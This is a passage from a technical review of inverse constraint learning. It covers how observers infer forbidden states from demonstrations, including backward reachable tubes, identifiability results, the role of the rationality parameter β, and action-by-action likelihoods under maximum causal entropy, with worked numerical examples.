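*Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2018) reports a two-cell row of this kind in an experiment on a five-by-five grid, with a U-shaped forbidden region and four demonstrators who took the shortest permitted path. The grid has 2²⁵ possible forbidden sets, about 34 million. Removing the sets that contained a visited cell left 256. Chou and colleagues then listed the shorter paths that the demonstrators had passed up, each of which must include at least one forbidden cell. That left three sets, which differed only in whether they forbade one particular cell, another, or both. No task on this grid has a shorter path through just one of the two cells, so more demonstrations would not have distinguished the three sets. With equal priors on these sets, each of the two cells would have a marginal probability of 2/3 of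 being forbidden.

Chou and colleagues also prove that if the demonstrator can move at most a distance Δx in one time step, an observer can prove a state forbidden only if it lies within Δx of the forbidden region's edge. To prove that a particular state is forbidden, the observer needs a trajectory that is better than the demonstrated one and on which every other state is known to be permitted. That trajectory has to enter the region at that state and leave on the next step, which is impossible for a state deep inside. In continuous time, the observer can prove only that states on the boundary are forbidden.

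Even the boundary may be only partly recoverable. When the demonstrator is minimising distance, a straight path has no shorter alternative, so it gives no evidence of whether the cells beside it are forbidden.

To fill in the rest, Chou and colleagues added a prior that favours maps on which neighbouring cells have the same status. With this prior, they reconstructed a U-shaped region without errors in a simulation where the demonstrator could move freely in two dimensions. However, part of the region came from the prior, which suits solid obstacles but would probably also mark a harmless courtyard as forbidden if forbidden cells surrounded it.

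Scobee and Sastry's algorithm missed the ban on up-left moves because such moves were unattractive, and it missed part of the walkers' obstacle because the cells it had already marked hid the rest. The output looks the same in both cases, but in a full posterior, each demonstration would make the ban on up-left moves slightly more probable, while the hidden obstacle cells would stay close to their prior.

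### States from which failure is unavoidable

The observer can also mark states as forbidden even though no rule forbids them. Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025), in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, give the example of a driver avoiding trees in a forest. The failure set F contains the states in which the car has hit a tree. But a state may include speed and heading as well as position, so there are also states in which the car has not yet hit anything but can no longer avoid a collision. For example, a car that brakes at 8 m/s² needs 25 metres to stop from 20 m/s, so if it is 15 metres from a wall at that speed and has no room to swerve, it will crash whatever the driver does.

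In control engineering, the backward reachable tube of F is F together with all the states from which entering F is unavoidable. A competent driver stays out of the whole tube, so no demonstration enters it.

Qadri and colleagues first prove that a demonstrator who avoids F and one who avoids the whole tube have the same best policies. A policy that avoids F must also avoid the tube, because anyone who enters the tube ends up in F, and the converse holds because the tube includes F. Both demonstrators therefore choose from the same policies. The same argument works for any set that contains F and lies within the tube, so all of these sets are likelihood-equivalent. Scobee and Sastry's recursive ban on actions that lead to dead ends is a version of the same idea on a grid.

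The second result concerns which of these sets a learning algorithm returns. Qadri and colleagues analyse a method from Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*. It trains a simulated learner to earn as much reward as possible under the current constraint, then trains a classifier to tell the learner's states from the demonstrator's. The classifier becomes the new constraint, and the process repeats. In the first round there is no constraint, and the ideal classifier gives each state s the score

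log(ρ_L(s) / ρ_D(s))

where ρ_L and ρ_D are the frequencies with which the learner and the demonstrator visit s. Inside the tube ρ_D is zero, so the score is infinite. Outside it the score is finite, as long as the demonstrator visits every such state at least occasionally. The states with an infinite score are then exactly the tube.

This proof needs strong conditions:

- The demonstrator must choose with enough randomness to have some chance of reaching every state outside the tube.
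- The observer must know the visiting frequencies exactly. With a finite sample, the score is infinite at every state that the learner visits and the demonstrator happened to miss, so the method forbids harmless states too.
- The demonstrator must guard against the worst possible disturbance, such as a gust of wind. Qadri and colleagues define the tube to include states from which only the worst wind would cause a crash, and a driver in ordinary weather could pass through some of them unharmed.

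With demonstrations from many tasks, no single demonstrator has to go everywhere. It is enough that together they cover the states outside the tube.

The claim in the paper's title is too strong for Bayesian methods. The ideal classifier returns the largest of the equivalent sets, much as maximum likelihood does when nothing limits the set's size. A posterior divides the probability among all of them according to the prior. A prior that favours small sets moves probability from the tube towards F, and can even move it past F to a set that forbids only the outer edge of the tree.

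Qadri and colleagues tested the theory on a simulated car with a round obstacle. The car had a basic forward speed of 0.6, and wind could push it at up to 0.6 along each axis. The driver could change the speed by up to 1.5 in the agile version, but only by up to 0.7 in the less agile one. The agile car could therefore reverse at 0.9, just faster than the strongest diagonal wind (0.85), while the other could reverse at only 0.1. They computed the true tubes with a standard solver and found a larger one for the less agile car. The constraints learned from about 200 start and goal positions resembled the tube in both cases. Qadri and colleagues attribute the remaining errors to places that the demonstrations rarely covered. They suggest that the effect had escaped notice because earlier researchers commonly used agile systems, for which the tube is almost the same as the obstacle.

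### Using the constraint on another vehicle

The tube depends on what the vehicle can do, so a constraint learned from one vehicle may not suit another. A lorry that slows at only 4 m/s² needs 50 metres to stop from 20 m/s, so it is unsafe at 30 metres from the wall, where the car is still safe.

Suppose the new vehicle's planner plans far enough ahead to stay out of the learned set. If the set contains all of F, the vehicle will not crash, but it may be too cautious. With a constraint learned from lorries, a car would avoid states it could easily handle, and it might find no permitted route. A constraint learned from an agile vehicle does not make a less agile one too cautious, because the learned set is close to F and the planner computes the new vehicle's stopping distances.

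Qadri and colleagues seem to be mistaken in claiming that moving a constraint from a moderately agile vehicle to a less agile one also makes the plan too cautious. In their analysis the vehicles differ only in the range of their controls, so the less agile one has the larger tube. The learned set therefore contains F and lies within the new vehicle's tube, so by the argument above, avoiding it is equivalent to avoiding F.

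The transfer is dangerous if the new vehicle waits until it reaches the edge of the learned set before taking evasive action. A lorry that starts to brake 25 metres from the wall, at the edge of the car's tube, will hit the wall.

To recover F itself, Qadri and colleagues propose collecting demonstrations from vehicles with different dynamics, learning a constraint from each, and keeping only the states that every learned constraint forbids. They have not tested this. If any one of the learned constraints misses a forbidden state, the result misses it too. A Bayesian observer could instead assume one shared F and compute each vehicle's likelihood with its own dynamics. A visit by the agile car would then show that a state is outside F, even if no lorry could safely enter it.

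For some purposes the tube is more useful than F. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (Yang and Sibai, 2025) uses a learned constraint to train a safety filter, which overrides a controller that is about to take the system into a state from which no controller could keep it safe. In four simulated systems, including a pendulum and a quadrotor, the filter did about as well as one trained with the true safety labels. The method assumes that the expert follows a known controller except where safety requires a different action. Yang and Sibai point out that if the expert deviates from that controller for any other reason, the learned set will be too large.

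### What the proofs about identifiability cover

A constraint is identifiable if enough data would single it out. Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, instead describe the whole set of cost functions that could explain a perfectly optimising expert. A cost function assigns each state-action pair a number, and the constraint limits the total. The conditions compare each action's expected future cost with that of the expert's own behaviour:

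- An action that the expert takes has the same cost.
- An action that the expert avoids, although it would earn more reward, has a higher cost. Otherwise the expert would have taken it.
- An action that the expert avoids and that would earn no more reward has no higher cost.

The third condition looks more like a convention than something the demonstrations could show, because the expert's behaviour would be just as optimal if a worse action were also banned. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes the usual goal as the minimum constraint set that best explains the data. In the three-route task, that set bans x but not z, however many trips the observer sees. The ideal classifier in Qadri and colleagues' proof instead returns the largest set, and the demonstrations fit both sets equally well.

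The choice matters when the reward changes. Yue and colleagues prove that a learned hard constraint keeps an agent out of a forbidden state-action pair in a new environment if the pair offers more reward than the expert's behaviour in both the old environment and the new one. The proof does not cover pairs that offer more reward only in the new environment. Suppose someone leaves a valuable parcel in z. The agent now needs to know whether z is forbidden, but the earlier demonstrations contain little evidence about it because nobody wanted to go there.

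Yue and colleagues also ran tests on four small grids, raising the reward at the goal from 1 to between 2 and 15 and the rate of random moves from 5% to 10%. The learned costs kept the agent out of the forbidden cells. But this was a fairly easy test of transfer, because all the reward was still at the goal and the agent presumably still stood to gain from the same shortcuts.

A known constraint can also keep an observer from identifying the reward. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives an example with one state and two actions, in which a rule allows the second action at most three quarters of the time. The expert takes it exactly that often. Raising the reward for that action would not change the expert's behaviour, so the observer can learn only a lower limit on how much the expert values it. This is a good reason to learn the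 reward from behaviour before the constraint applied, as Scobee and Sastry did with their walkers.

### Demonstrations of several tasks

Watching people do different tasks can reveal more about a constraint the tasks share. A cell that is out of the way in one task may be on the best route in another, and a visit during any task shows that the cell is allowed in all of them.

Kim and colleagues tested this with a simulated four-legged robot in a maze, using ten tasks with different starts and goals. The constraint to be learned was the position of the walls, which the robot could pass through for a penalty. The method inferred nonexistent walls when it learned from a single task, and these would have made more than half of the tasks impossible, but it recovered roughly the right maze when it learned from all ten.

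Pooling the demonstrations was essential. Kim and colleagues also learned a separate constraint from each of the ten tasks and combined them by taking either the average or the highest value for each cell, but neither worked. A likely reason is that most of the separate constraints forbid a cell that their own demonstrator had no reason to visit. The average can then forbid a cell even though a demonstrator crossed it in one task, and the highest value forbids a cell if any one of the constraints does. Taking the lowest value, as Qadri and colleagues propose for different vehicles, would preserve the evidence from that one visit.

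Recovering a constraint exactly requires far more varied demonstrations. Kim and colleagues represent each policy by how often it uses each state-action pair, so a policy is a point in a space with one dimension per pair. A limit on total cost is a flat surface in this space that separates safe policies from unsafe ones. Determining a flat surface in d dimensions takes d independent points on it, so their result requires as many different optimal experts as there are state-action pairs. For a nine-by-nine grid with eight moves per cell, that is about 650 experts. Each expert must also be exactly at the cost limit, so that it could earn more reward by exceeding it. Kim and colleagues consider exact recovery too strong a goal for realistic problems.

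They prove a weaker but more practical guarantee. If tasks are drawn at random from a fixed distribution, a learner that has seen enough of them will be nearly as safe as the experts and earn nearly as much reward, on average over new tasks from that distribution. The number of tasks needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidate constraints, but with the square of the task's length. The learner does not need information about cells that these tasks give it no reason to enter. But because the guarantee is an average, it does not rule out a serious violation in a rare task that leads through one of those cells.

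## The rationality parameter

The calculations for the three-route task have all used β = 1. With other values, the same trips through y lead to different conclusions, especially about z.

β is an exchange rate between reward and probability. If one permitted route is better than another by Δ units of reward, the trajectory likelihood makes the demonstrator e^(βΔ) times as likely to take it. A route that is one unit better is 1.1 times as likely at β = 0.1, 2.7 times at β = 1 and 148 times at β = 5. Only differences in reward matter, so adding the same amount to every route has no effect.

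Multiplying every reward by a constant changes the likelihood unless β is adjusted to match. Suppose the rewards of −2, −3 and −5 are minutes lost, and somebody rewrites them in seconds as −120, −180 and −300. A planner looking for the quickest route would choose the same one as before. But the likelihood depends on the product of β and the reward, so a β of 1 per minute is equivalent to a β of 1/60 per second. An observer who switches to seconds and keeps β = 1 has assumed a demonstrator 60 times as sensitive to lost time, who would almost never take y if x were open.

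A value of β can be interpreted only relative to the scale of the reward. In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) point out that when the reward is a weighted sum of features, doubling all the weights and halving β gives exactly the same predictions. They therefore fix the length of the weight vector at one before comparing values of β.

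### Folding β into the reward

Scobee and Sastry define β and then drop it from their formulas "without loss of generality", assuming that the given reward already has the right scale. McPherson and colleagues also write their likelihood without β. This is algebraically correct, because β times a reward function is another reward function. But it is much harder to supply a reward with the right scale than one that puts the routes in the right order. An observer who only specifies "minimise travel time", for example, has not set the scale.

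The greedy algorithm's output can depend on the rationality parameter. With the original rewards, banning z reduces the KL divergence by 0.127, just above the threshold of 0.1, so the algorithm bans it. If we multiply every reward by 1.2, which is equivalent to multiplying the parameter by 1.2, the reduction falls to 0.087 and the algorithm leaves z open, although the demonstrations and the ranking of the routes are the same.

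Scobee and Sastry's own experiments mostly avoid this problem. In the grid, the simulated demonstrators and the algorithm shared one reward, so the scale was right by construction. For the walkers, the reward weights were fitted to walks across the empty floor. This fit set the size of the weights as well as their proportions, so the variability of those walks determined β, even though β does not appear in the procedure. The result is valid for the second set of walks only if people choose their path as carefully around an obstacle as on an open floor.

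The observer also has to decide which reward β multiplies. *Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models* (Papadimitriou and Brown, 2024) infers constraints from people's rankings of demonstrations. It keeps β explicit but multiplies it by the average reward per step, because the demonstrations differ in length. If every step has a reward of −1, a route of 10 steps and a route of 20 steps both average −1, so the model predicts no preference between them. With total rewards, the odds of preferring the shorter route would be e^(10β) to 1.

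### Five trips at different values of β

The table gives the posterior after five trips through y, with equal priors on the four constraint sets. The second and third columns show how attractive x and z are to the demonstrator at each β.

| β | Takes x if nothing is banned | Takes z if only x is banned | x forbidden | z forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.27 | 0.99 | 0.83 |
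| 1 | 0.71 | 0.12 | 0.998 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.02 | over 0.999 | 0.52 |
| 5 | 0.99 | under 0.001 | over 0.999 | 0.50 |

At β = 0 the demonstrator would use each open route equally often, so the absence of x is exactly as strong evidence of a ban as the absence of z. As β rises, the demonstrator becomes more likely to take x if it is open and less likely to take z, so the absence of x becomes stronger evidence and the absence of z becomes weaker. By β = 5 the probability that z is banned has returned to its prior of one half. Once the observer is sure that x is banned, they would need to see about 15,000 more trips through y to double the odds that z is banned.

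The probability for x changes little down the column because five trips are ample evidence at any β. After one trip, the probability varies more, from 0.64 at β = 0 to 0.99 at β = 5.

The demonstrator in the first row chooses at random, but only among the permitted routes. They reveal more about the constraints than a careful demonstrator does. If x is the only forbidden cell, the random demonstrator goes through z on half of their trips, which shows that z is allowed, while the careful one may never go there.

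### The limit of perfect optimisation

As β grows without limit, all the probability moves to the best permitted trajectories. A constraint set then has a nonzero likelihood only if it blocks every trajectory better than the demonstrated one. In the three-route task, this leaves {x} and {x, z}. Chou and colleagues apply essentially the same rule to lower-cost trajectories.

The two approaches still differ when routes tie. Suppose we add a fourth route, through w, worth −3 like the one through y. A perfect optimiser allowed to use w would take the two routes equally often, so in the Boltzmann limit each trip through y doubles the odds of a ban on w. An observer who follows Chou and colleagues' rule learns nothing about w, because the route through w is no better than the one through y. Ties are common on grids, where a walker can often make the same moves in a different order.

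Assuming perfect optimisation also rules out mistakes. If a demonstrator goes through y once and z once, the trip through z makes sense only if y is forbidden, but the trip through y shows that y is allowed. Every constraint set then has likelihood zero, so the posterior is undefined.

Chou and colleagues deal with this by adding a tolerance. When they recorded people in a driving simulator, they treated a path as certainly unsafe only if it cost less than 90% of the human's path. Between 90% and 100%, the probability that it was unsafe fell linearly from one to zero. This tolerance has an advantage over β because it does not depend on whether we measure cost in minutes or seconds. However, adding the same amount to every path's cost can change the result. If the person takes the route through y, which costs 3 minutes, the 2-minute route through x costs about 67% as much and is treated as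 certainly unsafe. If both routes also include the same 20-minute walk, they cost 23 and 22 minutes, so x costs about 96% as much and falls within the tolerance. The Boltzmann model gives the same answer with or without the walk.

Some current methods still work near this limit. The method in *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) selects start and goal points to obtain informative demonstrations. It builds on methods that assume demonstrators are approximately locally optimal. A trajectory is locally optimal if no small permitted change would improve it.

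### Fitting β where the answer is known

Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) observe in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* that researchers often leave β out, which amounts to setting it to 1, or choose a constant by rule of thumb. They propose instead a calibration phase in which a person acts on a reward the observer knows, and the observer picks the β that makes the person's choices most probable. Setting the derivative of the log-likelihood to zero shows that, at this β, the average reward the model predicts equals the average the person earned.

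For example, suppose a person makes 100 trips on a floor where all three routes are known to be open, and takes x 60 times, y 30 times and z 10 times. Their average reward is −2.6. The model predicts this average at β ≈ 0.61, with 59, 32 and 9 trips through x, y and z. If the same person then makes five trips through y on a floor with unknown rules, the probability that z is forbidden is 0.78 at this β, compared with 0.65 at the default of β = 1.

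In constraint inference, the observer has to know both the reward and the constraints on the calibration floor to estimate β correctly. Suppose the person's true β is 1 but x is off limits during calibration, and the observer doesn't know this. The person's average reward is then −3.24, and the fitted β is about 0.06. The observer would conclude that a fairly careful person chooses almost at random, and on the next floor would suspect that nearly every cell the person didn't visit is off limits.

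Ghosal and colleagues concede that getting someone to adopt a reward on request may be hard. A known constraint is probably easier to arrange, since the experimenter can open every door or mark out a forbidden area. Scobee and Sastry's empty floor was in effect a calibration with a known constraint.

### What reward learning shows about a wrong β

Ghosal and colleagues tested calibration on grids where the reward depended on the colour of each cell. They simulated people with different true values of β and fitted β to 20 responses, five for each of four known rewards. They then tried to learn an unknown reward from five more responses. When the simulated people were very noisy, the fitted β gave much better results than β = 1 and nearly the same as the true value. Overestimating β did more harm than underestimating it.

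A study with seven people gave similar results. Each person demonstrated five rewards on a grid with deliberately slippery controls. The researchers fitted β on four of the rewards and used it to learn the fifth. This worked better than using β = 1. Fitting β made little difference when people only had to say which of two trajectories was better, because they did that almost perfectly.

Fitting β also helped with some simulated people who were not Boltzmann-rational. It reduced errors for short-sighted people, who give too little weight to later rewards, and their fitted β was nearly the same whichever reward they were pursuing. It did not reduce errors for people who were too optimistic or pessimistic about what would happen. The optimists' fitted β varied with the reward, so a value fitted on one task worked poorly on the next.

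*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* reports the same asymmetry. With few demonstrations, its method learned rewards best when it assumed a demonstrator less rational than the real one.

Ghosal and colleagues conclude that anyone without a good estimate of β should err on the low side. If a person's choice is worse than the best option by Δ, its probability under the true reward is at most e^(−βΔ), so with a high β, one mistake can lead the observer to reject the true reward. At β = 0, all rewards predict the same behaviour, so the observer keeps the prior.

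They also argue that if the person is optimal, the true reward fits their choices at least as well as any other, whatever β the observer assumes. But the printed proof leaves out the sum in the denominator. When the sum is included, doubling every reward makes an optimal person's choices more probable, so the claim does not hold in general. It also fails for constraints. If only x is forbidden and the demonstrator always takes y, a model that forbids both x and z fits better than the true one at every finite β.

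### Why a low β is not the safe choice for constraints

Assuming a high β is also risky when inferring constraints. Suppose nothing is forbidden and a careless person happens to take y. After this one trip, the inferred probability that x is banned is 0.99 if we assume β = 5 and 0.71 if we assume β = 0.5.

Assuming a low β is safe when inferring rewards, but not when inferring hard constraints. An observer inferring rewards who assumes β = 0 learns nothing, whereas one inferring hard constraints becomes 97% sure after five trips that x is forbidden, and equally sure that z is. Even a random demonstrator's behaviour depends on the constraints, because they determine which routes are open. Lowering β makes the observer less confident that attractive cells are forbidden, but more confident that unattractive ones are.

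Errors from setting β too low may also last longer. A demonstrator who is more careful than the observer assumed will hardly ever go through z, so a false ban on z can last for thousands of trips. When β is too high, the demonstrator is noisier than assumed and, if x is allowed, will probably go through it before long. A single visit rules out a ban on x at any β.

Which error matters more depends on how the observer will use the result. A false ban on z does almost no harm while nobody wants to go there. But if z is forbidden, an observer who assumed too high a β still has only the prior to judge z by, and may send a robot through it as soon as there is a reason to. The advice to err toward a low β therefore needs a separate justification in each application.

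### Inferring β and the constraint together

An observer who doesn't know β can treat it as another unknown:

P(C, β | D) ∝ P(D | C, β) P(C) P(β)

Adding up the result over all values of β gives the posterior for C, but β and C can explain the same behaviour. Suppose the observer thinks β is equally likely to be 0, 1 or 5 before seeing the five trips through y. The table shows what they would believe about β afterwards if they knew the constraint set.

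| If the constraint set is | β = 0 | β = 1 | β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.78 | 0.22 | under 0.001 |
| {x} | 0.02 | 0.34 | 0.64 |
| {z} | 0.96 | 0.04 | under 0.001 |
| {x, z} | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

If only x is forbidden, the demonstrator chose y over the worse route z on all five trips, which suggests a careful person. If x is allowed, they passed up the best route every time, which suggests a careless one. If both x and z are forbidden, y was the only route, so the trips give no information about β.

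Combining these cases gives a probability of 0.99 that x is forbidden and 0.66 that z is. The probability for z is below 0.71, the unweighted average across the three values of β, because the observer also learns a little about β. The three values of β now have probabilities of 0.23, 0.33 and 0.43.

When β is unknown, more trips through y would not settle whether z is forbidden. With β fixed at 1, the probability that z is forbidden reaches 0.93 after 20 trips and is almost 1 after 100. With β unknown, it is 0.74 after 20 trips and 0.75 after 100, because a careful person barred only from x would behave almost exactly like anyone barred from both cells. The near-certainty at β = 1 came from assuming that the demonstrator was careless enough to take z now and then if it were allowed.

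The observer can separate the two explanations by looking at choices that the unknown constraint does not affect, which are common in real trajectories. If someone wanders on floor known to be open, their β is probably low, so their absence from z is stronger evidence of a constraint there. This assumes that they are equally careful everywhere.

The confounding changes if the observer picks the single best-fitting pair of C and β instead of summing over β. As β grows, the fit of {x} approaches that of {x, z}, so the larger set loses its advantage. An observer with even a small preference for fewer constraints would then choose {x}.

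*Watch, Infer, Coordinate* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does add up over the unknown temperatures. In its setup, two robots carry an object, and one of them has an unknown physical limit, such as a joint that can't turn fully. An observer watches them and must later work with the limited robot on a new task. For each candidate limit, the method computes the probability of both robots' actions at several pairs of temperatures, one for each robot, and adds these up, weighted by a prior over the pairs. Each pair applies to all the demonstrations, so evidence about a robot's carefulness in one demonstration affects how the others are interpreted.

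The researchers tested the method in three simulated settings, with between 172 and 2,665 candidate limits. After eight demonstrations, the average error in the inferred limits was under 2% in each setting. A helper robot that used the inferred limits completed 93%, 85% and 63% of the new tasks, compared with 96%, 89% and 70% for one that knew the true limits.

These are good results, but Ye and colleagues generated the demonstrations from the same choice model that their method assumes. Their main comparisons also vary which robot's actions the method uses, not whether it knows the temperatures. It is therefore unclear how much summing over temperatures contributed to the results.

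Shah and colleagues estimate β without naming it when they fit reward weights to each group of demonstrators. If the length of a group's weight vector is not fixed, that length plays the role of β, so each group can have its own value of β. The method returns only one best estimate, so its output does not show when either a more careful group or a longer list of constraints would explain the data equally well.

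### A low β as a warning

Bobu and colleagues estimate β to detect when none of the observer's hypotheses is right. In one example, a person teaches a robot arm how to carry a cup by moving the arm by hand. The robot's hypotheses cover three things the person might care about: moving efficiently, keeping the cup near the table and keeping it away from a laptop.

A perfect simulated demonstration of staying near the table led to the right reward weights and the highest available β. A real person's demonstration of the same aim led to the right weights with a somewhat lower β. The researchers then simulated a perfect demonstration of keeping the cup away from the person's body, which was not among the three options. The posterior spread over all the weights and concentrated on the lowest values of β, because the movement looked random under every hypothesis. Bobu and colleagues suggest that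 the robot should stop and ask for clarification if the most likely β is below a threshold under every hypothesis.

The same test can work for constraints. Suppose a demonstrator goes through x five times and z five times but never through y. Whether or not y is forbidden, the best-fitting β is zero, because the demonstrator uses the best and worst routes equally often. The observer should probably suspect that the assumed reward is wrong.

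However, the test fails if the person always takes z, perhaps because they like the view. The set {x, y} then predicts every trip with probability 1 at any β, so a low β is no more likely than before and the observer gets no warning. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that a richer set of hypotheses makes such failures more common. The set is very rich if the observer allows any combination of unvisited cells to be forbidden, and the observer can then explain almost any consistent habit as obedience to a rule.

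### More than one β

A single β also assumes that people are equally careful about everything. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025) uses one inverse temperature for the choice of strategy and another for how well the demonstrator carries it out. The distinction could matter for constraint inference, because someone may choose a route with great care and then walk it sloppily. If the observer fits one β to the whole trajectory, the sloppy steps lower the estimate, and the observer then treats the person's absence from z as stronger evidence of a constraint than they should.

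*Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) gives each feature of the reward its own rationality value, because people do not attend to everything at once. It also uses different values for a person's first demonstrations and for later ones in which the robot has asked the person to attend to particular features. The method learns rewards, but the same idea would help prevent some false bans. If x is better than y only because x has a smoother floor, and the demonstrator never notices floors, their failure to take x is very weak evidence that x is forbidden.

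## Likelihoods built action by action

Scobee and Sastry's formula treats a whole trajectory as a single choice, which makes sense only if every move succeeds. Suppose the crossing at x is icy. Half the time the demonstrator gets across and loses nothing, and half the time they fall and lose 4, so they still lose 2 on average. With β = 1, a demonstrator who cares about the average should still take x on about 70% of trips if it is allowed.

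Two trajectories now pass through x, a lucky one and an unlucky one. To apply the formula, the observer might multiply each exponentiated reward by the probability of its outcome. Together the two trajectories then have a weight of ½e⁰ + ½e⁻⁴ = 0.509, nearly four times the 0.135 that x had before. The formula in effect treats the outcome as the demonstrator's choice. It therefore predicts that an unconstrained demonstrator takes x on 90% of trips and gets across safely on 98% of those, although the actual chance of crossing the ice safely is only half. Observing one trip through y then multiplies the odds of {x} against no constraint by 10 instead of 3.39.

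### The maximum causal entropy model

McPherson and colleagues avoid this error by modelling one action at a time, using only what the demonstrator knows when they act. Their method uses the principle of maximum causal entropy, which Brian Ziebart developed in 2010. The causal entropy of a policy is the average total entropy of its actions, each conditional on the state in which the demonstrator takes it. It excludes the randomness of the outcomes.

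The resulting model works backwards from the last time step:

Qₜ(s, a) = r(s, a) + E[Vₜ₊₁(s′)]

Vₜ(s) = log Σ exp(Qₜ(s, a)), summing over the permitted actions

π_C(a | s) = exp(Qₜ(s, a) − Vₜ(s)) if a is permitted, and 0 otherwise

Here r is the reward for one step, and E is the average over possible next states s′. Q is the value of taking an action, and V is the value of being in a state. This is the soft Bellman recursion. The ordinary Bellman recursion, which finds the best policy, has the same form but defines V as the largest Q.

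The logarithm comes from a small maximisation in each state. Suppose we already know the values Q of the permitted actions and want the action probabilities with the highest sum of average value and entropy:

Σ π(a) Q(a) − Σ π(a) log π(a)

Setting the derivative to zero makes π(a) proportional to exp(Q(a)). Putting this back into the sum gives log Σ exp(Q(a)), which is V. So V is the demonstrator's expected reward from here on plus the entropy of their remaining choices. At the start of the original three-route task, the expected reward is −2.36 and the entropy is 0.71, so V is −1.65. This is higher than the best route's value of −2 because the entropy term adds value for having several options.

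When every move is certain to succeed, the product of the action probabilities along a trajectory equals the probability from the trajectory formula, and exp(V) at the start equals Z(C). The two models differ only when outcomes are random. On the icy floor, Q for the x route is the plain average over outcomes, −2. The demonstrator therefore takes x with probability 0.705, and a trip through y multiplies the odds of the constraint by 3.39, as before.

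### Constraints on risk

Random outcomes also make it harder to define a violation. If the floor is slippery, a person can end up in a forbidden cell without meaning to. McPherson and colleagues therefore constrain the risk the demonstrator accepts. An action is permitted if, for every forbidden state, the chance of entering that state on the next step is at most a threshold ψ. Setting ψ = 1 removes the constraint, while ψ = 0 rules out any action that could lead to a forbidden state on the next step.

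Under this definition, a cell may be banned even if the demonstrator visits it. Someone who aims for the next cell and slips into x may still have chosen an action within the limit. To rule out a ban on x, the observer needs to see an action whose chance of leading into x was above ψ.

The limit applies to each step and each forbidden state separately. If ψ is 0.25, an action with a 20% chance of leading into each of four forbidden cells is within the limit, despite an 80% chance of a violation. Small risks can also add up over a trip. Someone who walks beside a forbidden cell for ten steps, with a 1.4% chance of slipping into it at each step, has about a 13% chance of entering it at least once. Describing a person who considers the risk of the whole trip would require a different model.

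Setting ψ to zero can make the task impossible. If every action in the cells next to a forbidden cell carries some risk of slipping into it, the demonstrator has no permitted action in those cells. They become dead ends, which would make cells further out dead ends too. McPherson and colleagues prevent this with a lower limit on ψ. For each state from which the demonstrator could enter the forbidden one, they find the lowest risk among the available actions, then set the limit to the highest of these values.

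Above that limit, they set ψ to the lowest value that does not rule out any demonstration. A stricter threshold removes more actions, so it fits better for the same reason that a larger constraint set does. Their method learns something closer to the largest risk that a demonstrator happened to take, although they conclude that it learns the demonstrators' risk tolerance as well as their constraints. Someone who would accept a 25% risk but never had a reason to take more than 5% will look much more cautious than they are.

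### How the constraint enters the likelihood

McPherson and colleagues write the probability of a sequence of actions as

exp(expected reward) / exp(V_C(s₀))

where V_C(s₀) is the value of the starting state under C. The numerator does not depend on C, so the constraint again matters only through a normaliser. To compare an enlarged constraint set C⁺ with the current set C⁰, they compute the ratio

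F = exp(V_C⁺(s₀)) / exp(V_C⁰(s₀))

The candidate constraint with the lowest F makes the demonstrations most likely. If all moves succeed, F equals 1 − p, where p is the probability that a demonstrator who obeys C⁰ would break the candidate constraint.

They also found a recursion for F. It goes backwards through the same states and actions as the one for V, so the observer can evaluate the addition of each candidate constraint to the current set in one pass. The algorithm then adds constraints one at a time, as Scobee and Sastry's does. The amount of computation grows with the cube of the number of states.

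When outcomes are random, however, this single normaliser is correct only on average. The actual likelihood is the product of the probabilities of the observed actions, and it includes a term for luck at each step, equal to the expected value of the next state minus the value of the state the demonstrator actually reached. These terms average to zero, but they depend on C and don't vanish for a particular trip.

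For example, suppose the demonstrator can either walk straight to the goal, a trip worth −2, or take a free shuttle that stops at random at one of two places. Stop A has the three usual routes, and stop B has a single route worth −2. The table shows how much each kind of trip multiplies the odds of a ban on x.

| What the demonstrator does | Single normaliser | Product of action probabilities |
|---|---|---|
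| Walks | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| Takes the shuttle, lands at A, goes through y | 1.33 | 2.45 |
| Takes the shuttle, lands at B | 1.33 | 0.72 |

The last row is evidence that x is allowed, although the demonstrator never came near it. The shuttle is a better choice if x is allowed, so taking it suggests that they expected to be able to use x. They then landed at B, where they had no opportunity to pass x up.

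With the trajectory formula, forbidding one more unvisited cell never makes the fit worse, but with a likelihood built action by action, it can. If demonstrators keep taking a risky shuttle that would be a poor choice with x closed, and keep landing at B, the observer should become more confident that x is open. An algorithm that ranks constraints by F alone misses this evidence.

### A test on a slippery grid

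McPherson and colleagues tested their algorithm on 100 simulated demonstrations in a grid with moves in eight directions. The demonstrators tried to minimize the distance they traveled, with some noise in their choices. On 10% of moves, they went in one of the seven directions they hadn't chosen. The threshold ψ was 0.25 for all true and candidate constraints on states.

The first three constraints the algorithm chose made the demonstrations much more likely, and the gains shrank after the fourth. The fifth was also a true constraint. The sixth was wrong and lay just at the edge of the area the demonstrators had used.

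The paper's text states that the algorithm had recovered the true constraints by the fifth step. But the caption to its results says that the sixth choice failed to find the constraints outside the demonstrated area, so some true constraints were evidently still missing.

The test shows that the method works when moves can slip, but it provides little evidence that the method can learn a risk tolerance. In the interior of this grid, a move has a 90% chance of reaching the cell the demonstrator aims for and about a 1.4% chance of reaching each other neighbour, so any threshold between the two permits the same actions. The simulated demonstrators also followed the model that the algorithm assumes, as they did in Scobee and Sastry's grid.

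### Causal entropy without a list of constraints

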